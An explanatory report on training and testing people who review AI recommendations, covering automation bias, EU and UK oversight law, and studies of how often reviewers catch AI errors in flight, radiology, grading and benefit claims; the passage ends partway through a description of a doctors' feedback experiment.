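# Teaching people to review AI recommendations critically: decision frameworks, training methods and evidence on whether reviewers catch errors

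## What human review of AI recommendations is and how it goes wrong

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person, the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. Organisations count on the reviewer to stop the system's mistakes. Researchers have studied human review in hospitals, finance, recruitment, national security and public administration.

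For example, an official in an unemployment office might review a claim from a warehouse worker who has lost their job. The employer's form gives the reason as resignation, and the AI system recommends refusing the claim. The same file contains, further down, a letter in which the employer ends the contract. The official can accept the recommendation, leaving the worker with nothing, or reject it and pay the claim.

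Nevada has built something close to this for unemployment appeals. A Google-run tool reads the documents and the hearing transcript and drafts a ruling, which a state employee called a referee must sign. According to Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the employment department's entry for a technology award, referees keep full authority and accountability for every decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the tool takes about five minutes per ruling and the referee's check adds 10 to 30 more. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The department's director said both faults were fixed, but a referee would have to catch errors like these in those 10 to 30 minutes. An opinion writer in The Nevada Independent reports that the department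 has since put the tool into use.

### The four possible outcomes

The recommendation is either right or wrong, and the official either accepts or rejects it. Suppose the system handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. That is about the most errors Nevada's contract would allow, since 90% of the rulings must be correct in the judgment of state workers. Suppose also that the official rejects 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 45 of the 900 right ones.

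| | AI is right (900 claims) | AI is wrong (100 claims) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official accepts | 855 correct decisions (appropriate reliance) | 60 errors (over-reliance) |
| Official rejects | 45 errors (under-reliance) | 40 correct decisions (appropriate reliance) |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The official's catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations they reject, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Their false override rate is the share of right recommendations they reject, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

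The office makes 60 + 45 = 105 errors, five more than the 100 it would have made without a reviewer. The 5% false override rate adds more errors than the 40% catch rate removes because it applies to nine times as many claims. Review lowers the total only when the reviewer overturns more wrong recommendations than right ones. It also changes who gets a wrong decision, since 40 claimants gain a correct decision and 45 lose one.

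The arithmetic assumes a yes-or-no decision, so that rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right result. In practice, reviewers often have to work out the right answer themselves after rejecting a wrong one. For example, a Nevada referee who rejects a bad draft ruling still has to write a good one.

These numbers are invented, but research has found the same pattern. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* surveys studies, including some in which human overseers introduced errors into outputs that had been accurate or fair, and concludes that people tend both to over-rely and to under-rely on AI. It also raises the problem of how doctors who diagnose 80% of patients correctly would recognize the mistakes of an AI system that diagnoses 90% correctly. If they overrode the system every time they disagreed with it, their accuracy would still be 80%.

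### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Over-reliance means that a reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation, whatever the reason. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to use an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the official refuses the warehouse worker's claim despite the letter in the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the system fails to flag that two weeks of wages are missing from a claim and the official passes it.

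*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) adds that the bias is present only if evidence against the recommendation was available. If the employer's letter had never been in the file, the official's acceptance of the recommendation would still count among the 60 errors in the table, but closer reading would not have prevented it. The paper also distinguishes a weak form, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of it but follows the system anyway. An official who never gets as far as the letter needs a reason to keep reading, while one who has read it and still refuses the claim needs something else, perhaps more confidence to disagree.

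Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has been reliable. The official reads every page in January and, after five months of sound recommendations, only the summary in June. A Nevada state senator, Skip Daly, described the worry to The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Researchers disagree about how far this differs from automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bis*

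Some researchers treat automation complacency and automation bias as distinct but overlapping, while *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the terms interchangeably. The difference matters when tracking reviewers over time, because complacency should reduce the share of errors they catch as they see more good recommendations, whereas automation bias can appear on the first day.

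Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. People who have seen an algorithm make a mistake often discount or override its later advice, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this finding to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). An official who caught the system misreading one dismissal letter and now distrusts it on every dismissal contributes to the 45 false overrides.

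### From control rooms to flight simulators

Engineers met the reviewer's problem long before AI systems drafted benefit rulings. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and flight decks where designers had automated the routine work and left a person to watch and to take over when something went wrong. Automation removes the practice this person needs. Manual skill decays without use, and so does the knowledge needed for diagnosis, because people recall best what they use often. They also build this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge worried that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would lack. Similarly, an official who has decided thousands of claims unaided knows what a doubtful resignation looks like, but a successor who has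 only ever checked drafts may not.

If a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no clear grounds for judging its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also doubted that people would retain classroom theory without practical exercises, which is a caution for AI literacy training (general teaching about how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output).

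Bainbridge ran no experiment and argued from experience in industrial plants and other people's studies. Parts of the argument also apply poorly to office work. One part relies on the finding that nobody can watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour, but an official reviewing claims has something new to read in each one.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues measured automation bias in the 1990s. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots using it shut that engine down, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

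*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid on the same simulated flight task. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when any of four gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could err, and told everyone that the gauges were always right.

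Out of 100 events, the aid gave no output on six and a false directive on another six. Those false directives were planted errors, which are wrong recommendations that someone inserts on purpose to train or test reviewers. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figure for unaided students on the false-directive events comes from subtracting the other rows from their total.

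| Events | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a false directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided group also followed 65% of the false directives, although the gauges or the map in front of them showed that the directives were wrong. Nearly a quarter of the group followed all six false directives, and only one student followed none.

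In Skitka and colleagues' study, students with the aid responded correctly to five more of the 100 events than students without it. They gained about eleven correct responses on the events where the aid worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. The published abstract's claim that unaided participants outperformed aided ones holds only for those twelve events. At these rates of gain and loss, the aid would no longer improve overall performance if it failed on about one event in five, though people might well trust a worse aid less.

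Professional pilots did no better than students at a desktop simulator in a trial that Aviation Today (2000) describes. Experimenters reminded the pilots of five signs of a real engine fire besides the warning message. The pilots then flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

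The effect also occurs outside cockpits. Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields and found that wrong advice from clinical decision aids raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

### Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations: saving effort, anchoring on the first answer, the perceived authority of the machine, and divided responsibility. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

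The best-supported explanation for why people accept wrong recommendations is that it saves them the effort of checking. Skitka tested this by removing the need to check. Seventy students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. They chose between the two sources 18 times, and each time were told how reliable both were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 students, gave −0.01. People showed no general preference for the computer when the contrary evidence was in front of them, so the simulator errors probably came from not looking at it. But the students made these choices on paper with no other task to do, so the results can't rule out that busy people look at the evidence and then discount it.

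Later work supports this. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people are more likely to trust a recommendation too much when it is harder to verify. They also describe a personnel selection experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. For the official, a recommendation is harder to check against a dismissal letter on page 40 than against one on page 1.

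Anchoring, the pull of whatever answer a person sees first, also has good experimental support, since researchers can vary the order in which people see the AI's suggestion and form their own judgment. In a study by Agudo and colleagues that Romeo and Conti review, participants who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were significantly more likely to go along with it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues found a stronger pull when people had less time to decide after seeing the suggestion. One kind of cognitive forcing, a step that makes the reviewer think before accepting, is meant to counter anchoring. For example, the official might have to record "pay" or "refuse" before the recommendation appears. But people also anchor on their own first answers. Cabitza and colleagues found that some medical readers who judged first then stuck to that judgment when the AI disagreed,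 which risks replacing over-reliance with under-reliance.

The authority of the machine is a more doubtful explanation. Trust plays some part, but reviewers can think poorly of a system and still follow its recommendations. The students in the flight experiment estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, below its actual 94%, and still followed most of its false directives. Romeo and Conti report that radiologists in a study by Gaube and colleagues rated advice lower when it came from an AI but relied on it anyway. However, Küper and colleagues found that trust accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on AI. Jovchevski and colleagues note that in early work by Skitka's group, belief in the computer's superiority strongly predicted compliance when all the information was easy to reach, but the link was relatively weak in later work.

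Divided responsibility has the weakest support as an explanation. In the flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But they answered the questionnaire after the task, so their answers may partly be excuses for their errors. Skitka also tested 144 students working alone or in pairs, and having a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. This suggests that requiring a second signature may be a poor safeguard in offices, although the second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do. Kupfer and colleagues found that stressing people's responsibility did not significantly change how much they checked, while Goddard and colleagues list accountability among the things that reduce automation bias.

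Reviewers can also be selective about which recommendations they accept. Romeo and Conti describe three studies that found no automation bias. In one of them, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants used an algorithm's scores to decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when a teacher with a Dutch name had a similar score. If benefit officials behave the same way, the 60 accepted errors and the 45 false overrides will fall unevenly across claimants, and the office's overall catch rate and false override rate would not show it.

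## Setting out what a reviewer must be able to do

"Check the AI's recommendation" is too vague to teach or test. The benefit office needs a list of specific things its officials must be able to do. Part of that list comes from European and British law, and much of the rest comes from research on when oversight works.

### The EU AI Act

The main oversight duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The duties are split between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. In the benefit office's case, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

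Article 14 deals mainly with how the provider builds and supplies the system. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias)
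- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it with a stop button or something similar.

Awareness of automation bias is a poor target for training, because people can know about the bias and still follow wrong recommendations. The pilots in the engine-fire trial acted on a warning they knew was not enough by itself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also find awareness of automation bias out of place in Article 14. Automation bias is only one of many psychological influences on a reviewer, and the article doesn't mention exhaustion or motivation.

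According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers have a separate duty to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define competence, so the office has to work out what its officials need to know. Deployers must also suspend a system and notify the provider and the regulator if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An official who keeps seeing the same mistake therefore needs to know who to report it to.

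Article 4 covers AI literacy and applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Union reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. Even under the old wording, the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers* said that organisations did not have to measure what employees knew. An office could probably comply by giving everyone a general course, without checking whether anyone had become better at catching errors.

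Article 4 is also the only one of the three that applies in December 2026. The Omnibus kept the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed both from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefit office that starts using a high-risk system in mid-2027 and never significantly changes its design will therefore not have to comply with Article 14 until August 2030.

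### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

UK data protection law has no comparable list of abilities. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it was made with "no meaningful human involvement", a rule that took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

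An organisation may therefore let the machine decide in many cases, but it must then give people safeguards, including information about the decision, a chance to contest it and human intervention. Having a reviewer merely sign off on the machine's decisions does not release the organisation from these obligations.

*Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains when a person's involvement in a decision counts as meaningful. The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count.

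That page is part of the ICO's hiring report, *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated ones. The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common the problem is across the economy.

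One of the ICO's case studies shows how this can happen despite training. A tool rates candidates red, amber or green and gives the hiring manager a copy of each candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager carried them out.

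This manager had the information, the power to decide and the right instructions. Repeating the instructions would probably change little, but giving the manager fewer applications to review might help. The case also shows that a reviewer can check one kind of recommendation carefully and barely look at another. A benefit official who read closely only the claims that the system recommended paying would miss the warehouse worker's letter.

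Details of the UK test may still change. The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as draft guidance on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the job.

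Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or the workplace ignores their decisions. An official who has been taught how to reject a recommendation still needs the authority to do so, which only the office can grant. More training will not help the claimants if a supervisor routinely reverses the official's rejections.

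Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Teaching can contribute most here, since the official can learn the benefit rules, the system's usual mistakes and the meaning of its output. But the official also needs a screen that shows the file and time to read it. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 covers understanding the system's output but never mentions its input. In Nevada's tests the drafting tool missed some documents, and a referee who didn't know which ones it had processed would have had trouble noticing the omission.

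A reviewer has self-control if they can choose any of the available courses of action and then carry it out. Someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack it because the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep has the same effect. Training might help reviewers notice sooner that their attention is slipping, but what they do about it depends on breaks, workload and variety in the job.

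A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for applicants of colour clearly fails this requirement, but ordinary conflicts between duties are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates, but can correct unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. A benefit official whose bonus depends on closing 40 claims a day has a reason not to look for problems. Requiring officials to justify every override in writing could also backfire, since those who expect to struggle with the explanation may accept recommendations they doubt. Teaching can make the purpose of the job clear, but it can't remove these incentives.

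Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training than this suggests. They chart 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, and training is the only one they credit with helping all four conditions. However, the chart is based on their reasoning, not on measurements, and they say parts of it need considerable empirical research. The ICO's example of the hiring manager is a reason for caution about whether training improves anything except knowledge.

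Sterz and colleagues also require all of the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, an official who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to stop a wrong refusal is not morally responsible for failing to stop it. The office may well be responsible if it could have supplied what the official lacked.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind can work. Sterz and colleagues report that he analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit fully automated decisions and to preserve human discretion. Those policies assume that people can oversee the systems. Green argues that the evidence contradicts this, because people miss wrong outputs and override right ones, and measures such as training and confidence scores have produced inconsistent gains. If he is right, people can't do what an oversight rule requires,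 and the rule may serve mainly to make a flawed system look acceptable.

The benefit office in the earlier example fits this description because review adds to its errors, yet a person signs every decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of the same "illusion of human control" in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where people are given responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to do it.

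Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since human operators have caught automated errors in some studies, and that oversight should not be dismissed before anyone has defined what would make it effective. A stronger reply is to word the duty so that it is possible to tell when an office has failed it. This is close to Green's own remedy, which, as Sterz and colleagues describe it, is for institutions to show that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

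Gaube and colleagues offer a suitable standard for effective oversight, which is how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it appropriately, up to the point where the person and the system together do better than either alone. The last goal matters for the benefit office because meeting it depends on the harm that reviewers add as well as the harm they prevent.

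A testable duty might therefore require that, before the system goes live, officials using it on claims with known answers make fewer errors than the system makes alone. If they wrongly overrode 5% of the 900 correct recommendations in every 1,000 claims, they would add 45 errors, so they would have to catch more than 45 of the 100 wrong recommendations. The official in the example catches 40 and would fail. The office would then have to improve the review or stop presenting it as a safeguard.

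Measuring how often reviewers agree with the system is a poor substitute for such a test. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is essential. A perfect reviewer of the 1,000 claims would accept 90% of the recommendations, and the official in the example accepts 91.5%. Someone who rejected 100 claims at random would also accept 90%, but would catch only about 10 of the 100 errors.

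So far, offices can choose whether to adopt the testable duty. Neither Articles 14 and 26 nor the UK definition of meaningful involvement requires a particular catch rate. Sterz and colleagues expected that standards bodies and courts would have to settle what "effectively overseen" means in Article 14. Until someone does, Green's objection applies to any office that relies on reviewers it has never tested. Even a good test result would not answer every criticism, because officials can catch a system's mistakes while the rules it applies remain unfair.

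### The abilities a benefit official needs

The table turns these duties and conditions into eight abilities. It assumes that the office has given the official the authority to reject a recommendation, access to the whole file and enough time to read it. If any of these is missing, a poor test result may be weak evidence of the official's ability. The table leaves out good intentions because people tend to behave better when they know they are being tested. Unannounced checks during ordinary work give a better idea of what officials do when they think nobody is watching.

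| The official can | For example | A way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide a claim without the system | Applies the rules on resignation and dismissal correctly | Give old claims with the recommendation hidden |
| Say where the system tends to fail | Knows that it sometimes misreads why a job ended | Ask which of several claims it is most likely to get wrong |
| Tell what the system read and what its output means | Sees that it used the employer's form but not the letter | Leave one document out of the system's input |
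| Find evidence against a recommendation | Reaches the letter ending the warehouse worker's contract | Put the decisive document deep in the file and ask for reasons |
| Notice problems that the system did not flag | Spots that two weeks of wages are missing | Include claims with an unflagged problem |
| Reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones | Pays the warehouse worker but upholds a sound refusal in the next file | Mix right and wrong recommendations, and score both the catch rate and the false override rate |
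| Override the system, correct the decision and report the fault | Writes a new decision and tells the right person that the error keeps recurring | Run through the whole procedure on a practice copy of the software |
| Keep checking over time and across all kinds of claim | Reads as carefully in June as in January, and checks refusals as well as payments | Plant errors late in the day and again months after training |

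## Measuring how often reviewers miss AI errors

An office can only tell whether training helped if it tested its officials beforehand. It needs their catch rate, their false override rate and some idea of how they would have decided without the system.

### Designing the test

The benefit office could begin with old claims for which it knows the right outcome, perhaps because an appeal tribunal settled them. It would then run the system on these claims, select some right and some wrong recommendations, and ask officials to review them as they would at work. The test needs both kinds because an official who rejected everything would get a perfect score if it contained only errors.

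Half the officials should decide the same claims with the recommendations hidden. Suppose that officials who see the recommendations catch 40 of the 100 wrong ones. If the other officials decide 70 of those 100 claims correctly, seeing the recommendations led to about 30 more wrong decisions. If the others also get only 40 right, seeing the recommendations didn't reduce accuracy on those claims. In that case, the officials probably don't know the benefit rules well enough, and a course on automation bias would help them little.

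*From Text to Trust* (2025) made this comparison by scoring people who never saw the AI's recommendations as if they had. It counted how often their own answers happened to match a wrong recommendation or differ from a right one.

Knowing how accurate reviewers are without AI can considerably change how we interpret their failure to catch its errors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and diagnosed each ear as normal, acutely infected, or holding fluid without an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with suggested diagnoses from an invented AI system that was wrong on three of them. On those three, accuracy fell from 41% without the AI to 25% with it.

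Participants gave 777 pairs of diagnoses for the three photographs, first without the AI and then with it. After seeing the AI's suggestion, they were wrong 585 times. In 411 of those cases they had also been wrong beforehand, so the AI can't have made them abandon a correct diagnosis. They did abandon a correct diagnosis in the other 174 cases, more than half of the 322 they had originally got right. Another 44 diagnoses went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be second thoughts, since the second round followed immediately and nobody repeated the task without the AI.

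Other researchers leave longer gaps or add more sessions. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times. They saw no AI results in the first session and invented results in the other three, with 12 of the 90 results wrong. Testing the same people repeatedly takes fewer participants, but practice and memory may affect the later sessions if the session without AI always comes first. Randomly assigning officials to separate groups avoids these effects.

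In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial on work much like the benefit office's, with caseworkers who help people with US food assistance and other programmes. Caseworkers without a chatbot scored 49%. At that level, many would struggle to recognise a wrong suggestion however carefully they read it. The researchers also varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%, which let them see how caseworkers' decisions change as the advice gets worse.

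Another choice is whether to ask each official for a decision before showing the recommendation. Asking first shows who changed their mind, but it also changes the job. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their own first guess and that many real workflows have no such step. The step is still standard in research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure with more than one step. An office whose officials normally see the recommendation from the start should also show it from the start when testing them.

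Each official also needs to face enough errors. Someone who catches 40% of errors on average will catch between 2 and 8 of 12 planted errors in about 96% of tests. A test with 12 errors therefore can't reliably distinguish a weak official from a fairly good one, although the average across many officials varies much less.

### Why agreement, accuracy and trust mislead

Agreement with the AI is easy to log, but a normal-looking agreement rate can hide poor judgment, as with the reviewer who rejected 100 claims at random. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system gets seven out of ten recommendations right, and a reviewer accepts seven of the ten. The reviewer may make anywhere from four to ten correct decisions, depending on which seven they accept.

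Overall accuracy can rise because reviewers have stopped checking. Suppose reviewers can't tell the same system's right recommendations from its wrong ones and accept half at random. They will be right 50% of the time. If a course persuades them to accept 90%, still at random, they will be right 66% of the time, but their catch rate will fall from 50% to 10%. Something similar happened in the eardrum study. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the AI because it was right on 18 of the 21 photographs (86%), even though they did worse on the three it got wrong.

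The catch rate is also incomplete by itself. According to *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones in fairly clear-cut cases. Their catch rate was therefore 41.3%, slightly better than the benefit official's 40%, but their false override rate was 15.3%, about three times the official's. If a system were right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, reviewers with those rates would correct about 41 errors and introduce about 138.

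Combining the two rates into one score loses this information. The same paper subtracts one acceptance rate from the other to get a "Calibrated Trust" of 26.0%. Workers who accepted 41% of the correct answers and 15% of the incorrect ones would get the same score despite rejecting most of the chatbot's answers.

Trust questionnaires measure attitudes to a system as a whole, but reviewers have to judge one recommendation at a time. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A rise in trust after training could therefore mean better or worse decisions, depending on how often the system errs. Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

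Another mistake is to assume that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer has found the right one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* scores residents (doctors in specialist training) this way. It counts a resident as showing automation bias if they give the AI's wrong answer, and treats any other answer as correct. But on a scale with several categories, a resident can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose a different wrong one.

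For each wrong recommendation, the benefit office should record whether the official accepted it, corrected it or replaced it with a different wrong decision, such as paying the warehouse worker the wrong amount. If officials often replace one wrong decision with another, they are catching errors but need more practice deciding claims themselves.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early and much-cited test of this problem with modern AI. In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The experience figures in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New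 Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, the beginners did almost as well as radiologists with more than a decade of practice. An office that looked only at those cases would conclude that people using the tool don't need experience.

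A radiologist could reject the suggested grade and choose another wrong one, so the last column is not a catch rate. The gap of 60 percentage points for beginners also doesn't measure how much harm the suggestions did, because Dratsch and colleagues had no readings without AI to show how many of those 12 mammograms the beginners would have graded correctly by themselves. There is some direct evidence that the suggestions influenced them, though. When the system suggested too high a grade, beginners followed it significantly more than either of the other groups did.

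*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline of how reviewers perform without AI, and it tests a commercial AI product with its own real errors. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate on those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers missed some of these cancers even without the AI, but they missed about twice as many with it.

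The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases where the AI wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 21% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy mammogram on which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The AI gave its marks on that image suspicion scores of 35% and 10%, and perhaps these low scores reassured readers.

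With the AI, these readers made more omission errors but raised fewer false alarms. A single average over all 28 AI mistakes would have hidden this difference. A test for the benefit office should likewise separate problems the system failed to flag from recommendations that were wrong. Eye tracking also suggested that readers looked around less on the cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second when they used the AI and 0.47 when they didn't. That fits the earlier evidence that people miss errors because they search less, although the difference is small.

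### Teachers and unfair marks

Radiologists can disagree with an AI system because the image is ambiguous. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed most of that ambiguity by giving 1,339 Greek teachers a checklist showing which of the five answers in a piece of student work were correct. The work came with a mark of 5 out of 10. This was too harsh for the teachers who saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and too lenient for those who saw work with only one, which deserved 2.

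The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave the work a new mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. This measure captures partial corrections. For example, a teacher who raised an unfair 5 to a 7 had rejected the recommendation but still left the student one point below the fair mark.

With harsh marks, the average remaining gap was about 1.39 points under the colleague label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of about 14%. After adjustment for differences between teachers and counties, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. With lenient marks, the remaining gaps were about 1.9 points under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label, and the difference was not statistically significant.

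Most of the problem had little to do with AI. The original mark was three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it still left an average gap of 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair mark, even with the checklist. The AI label widened the gap only when the original mark was harsh. Some teachers may have had reasons to depart from the checklist, but the result held when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

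The reason for the difference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers see strictness as a sign of competence in an AI system, and in their statistical analysis, teachers' perceptions of the AI's ability account for much of the effect. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's whether the marks were harsh or lenient, which doesn't fit this explanation well. They also rated ability after giving their own mark, so the ratings may partly reflect the mark they had just given.

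The teachers corrected harsh AI marks less than harsh marks from a colleague, even though they were sceptical of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03, and they rated its ethical acceptability at −1.33.

A harsh mark resembles a wrong refusal by the benefit office, and a lenient mark resembles a wrong payment. To find out whether officials show the same pattern, the office can score the two kinds of error separately. An overall catch rate of 40% could mean that officials catch 60% of wrong payments and only 20% of wrong refusals.

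### Doctors who saw the results of their decisions

An official who never hears what happened to a claimant has little chance of discovering a fault in the system. Feedback may not solve this. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors who saw the results could learn that an AI system's classification was wrong.

In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients. An AI system had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half not very sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were uninformative because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

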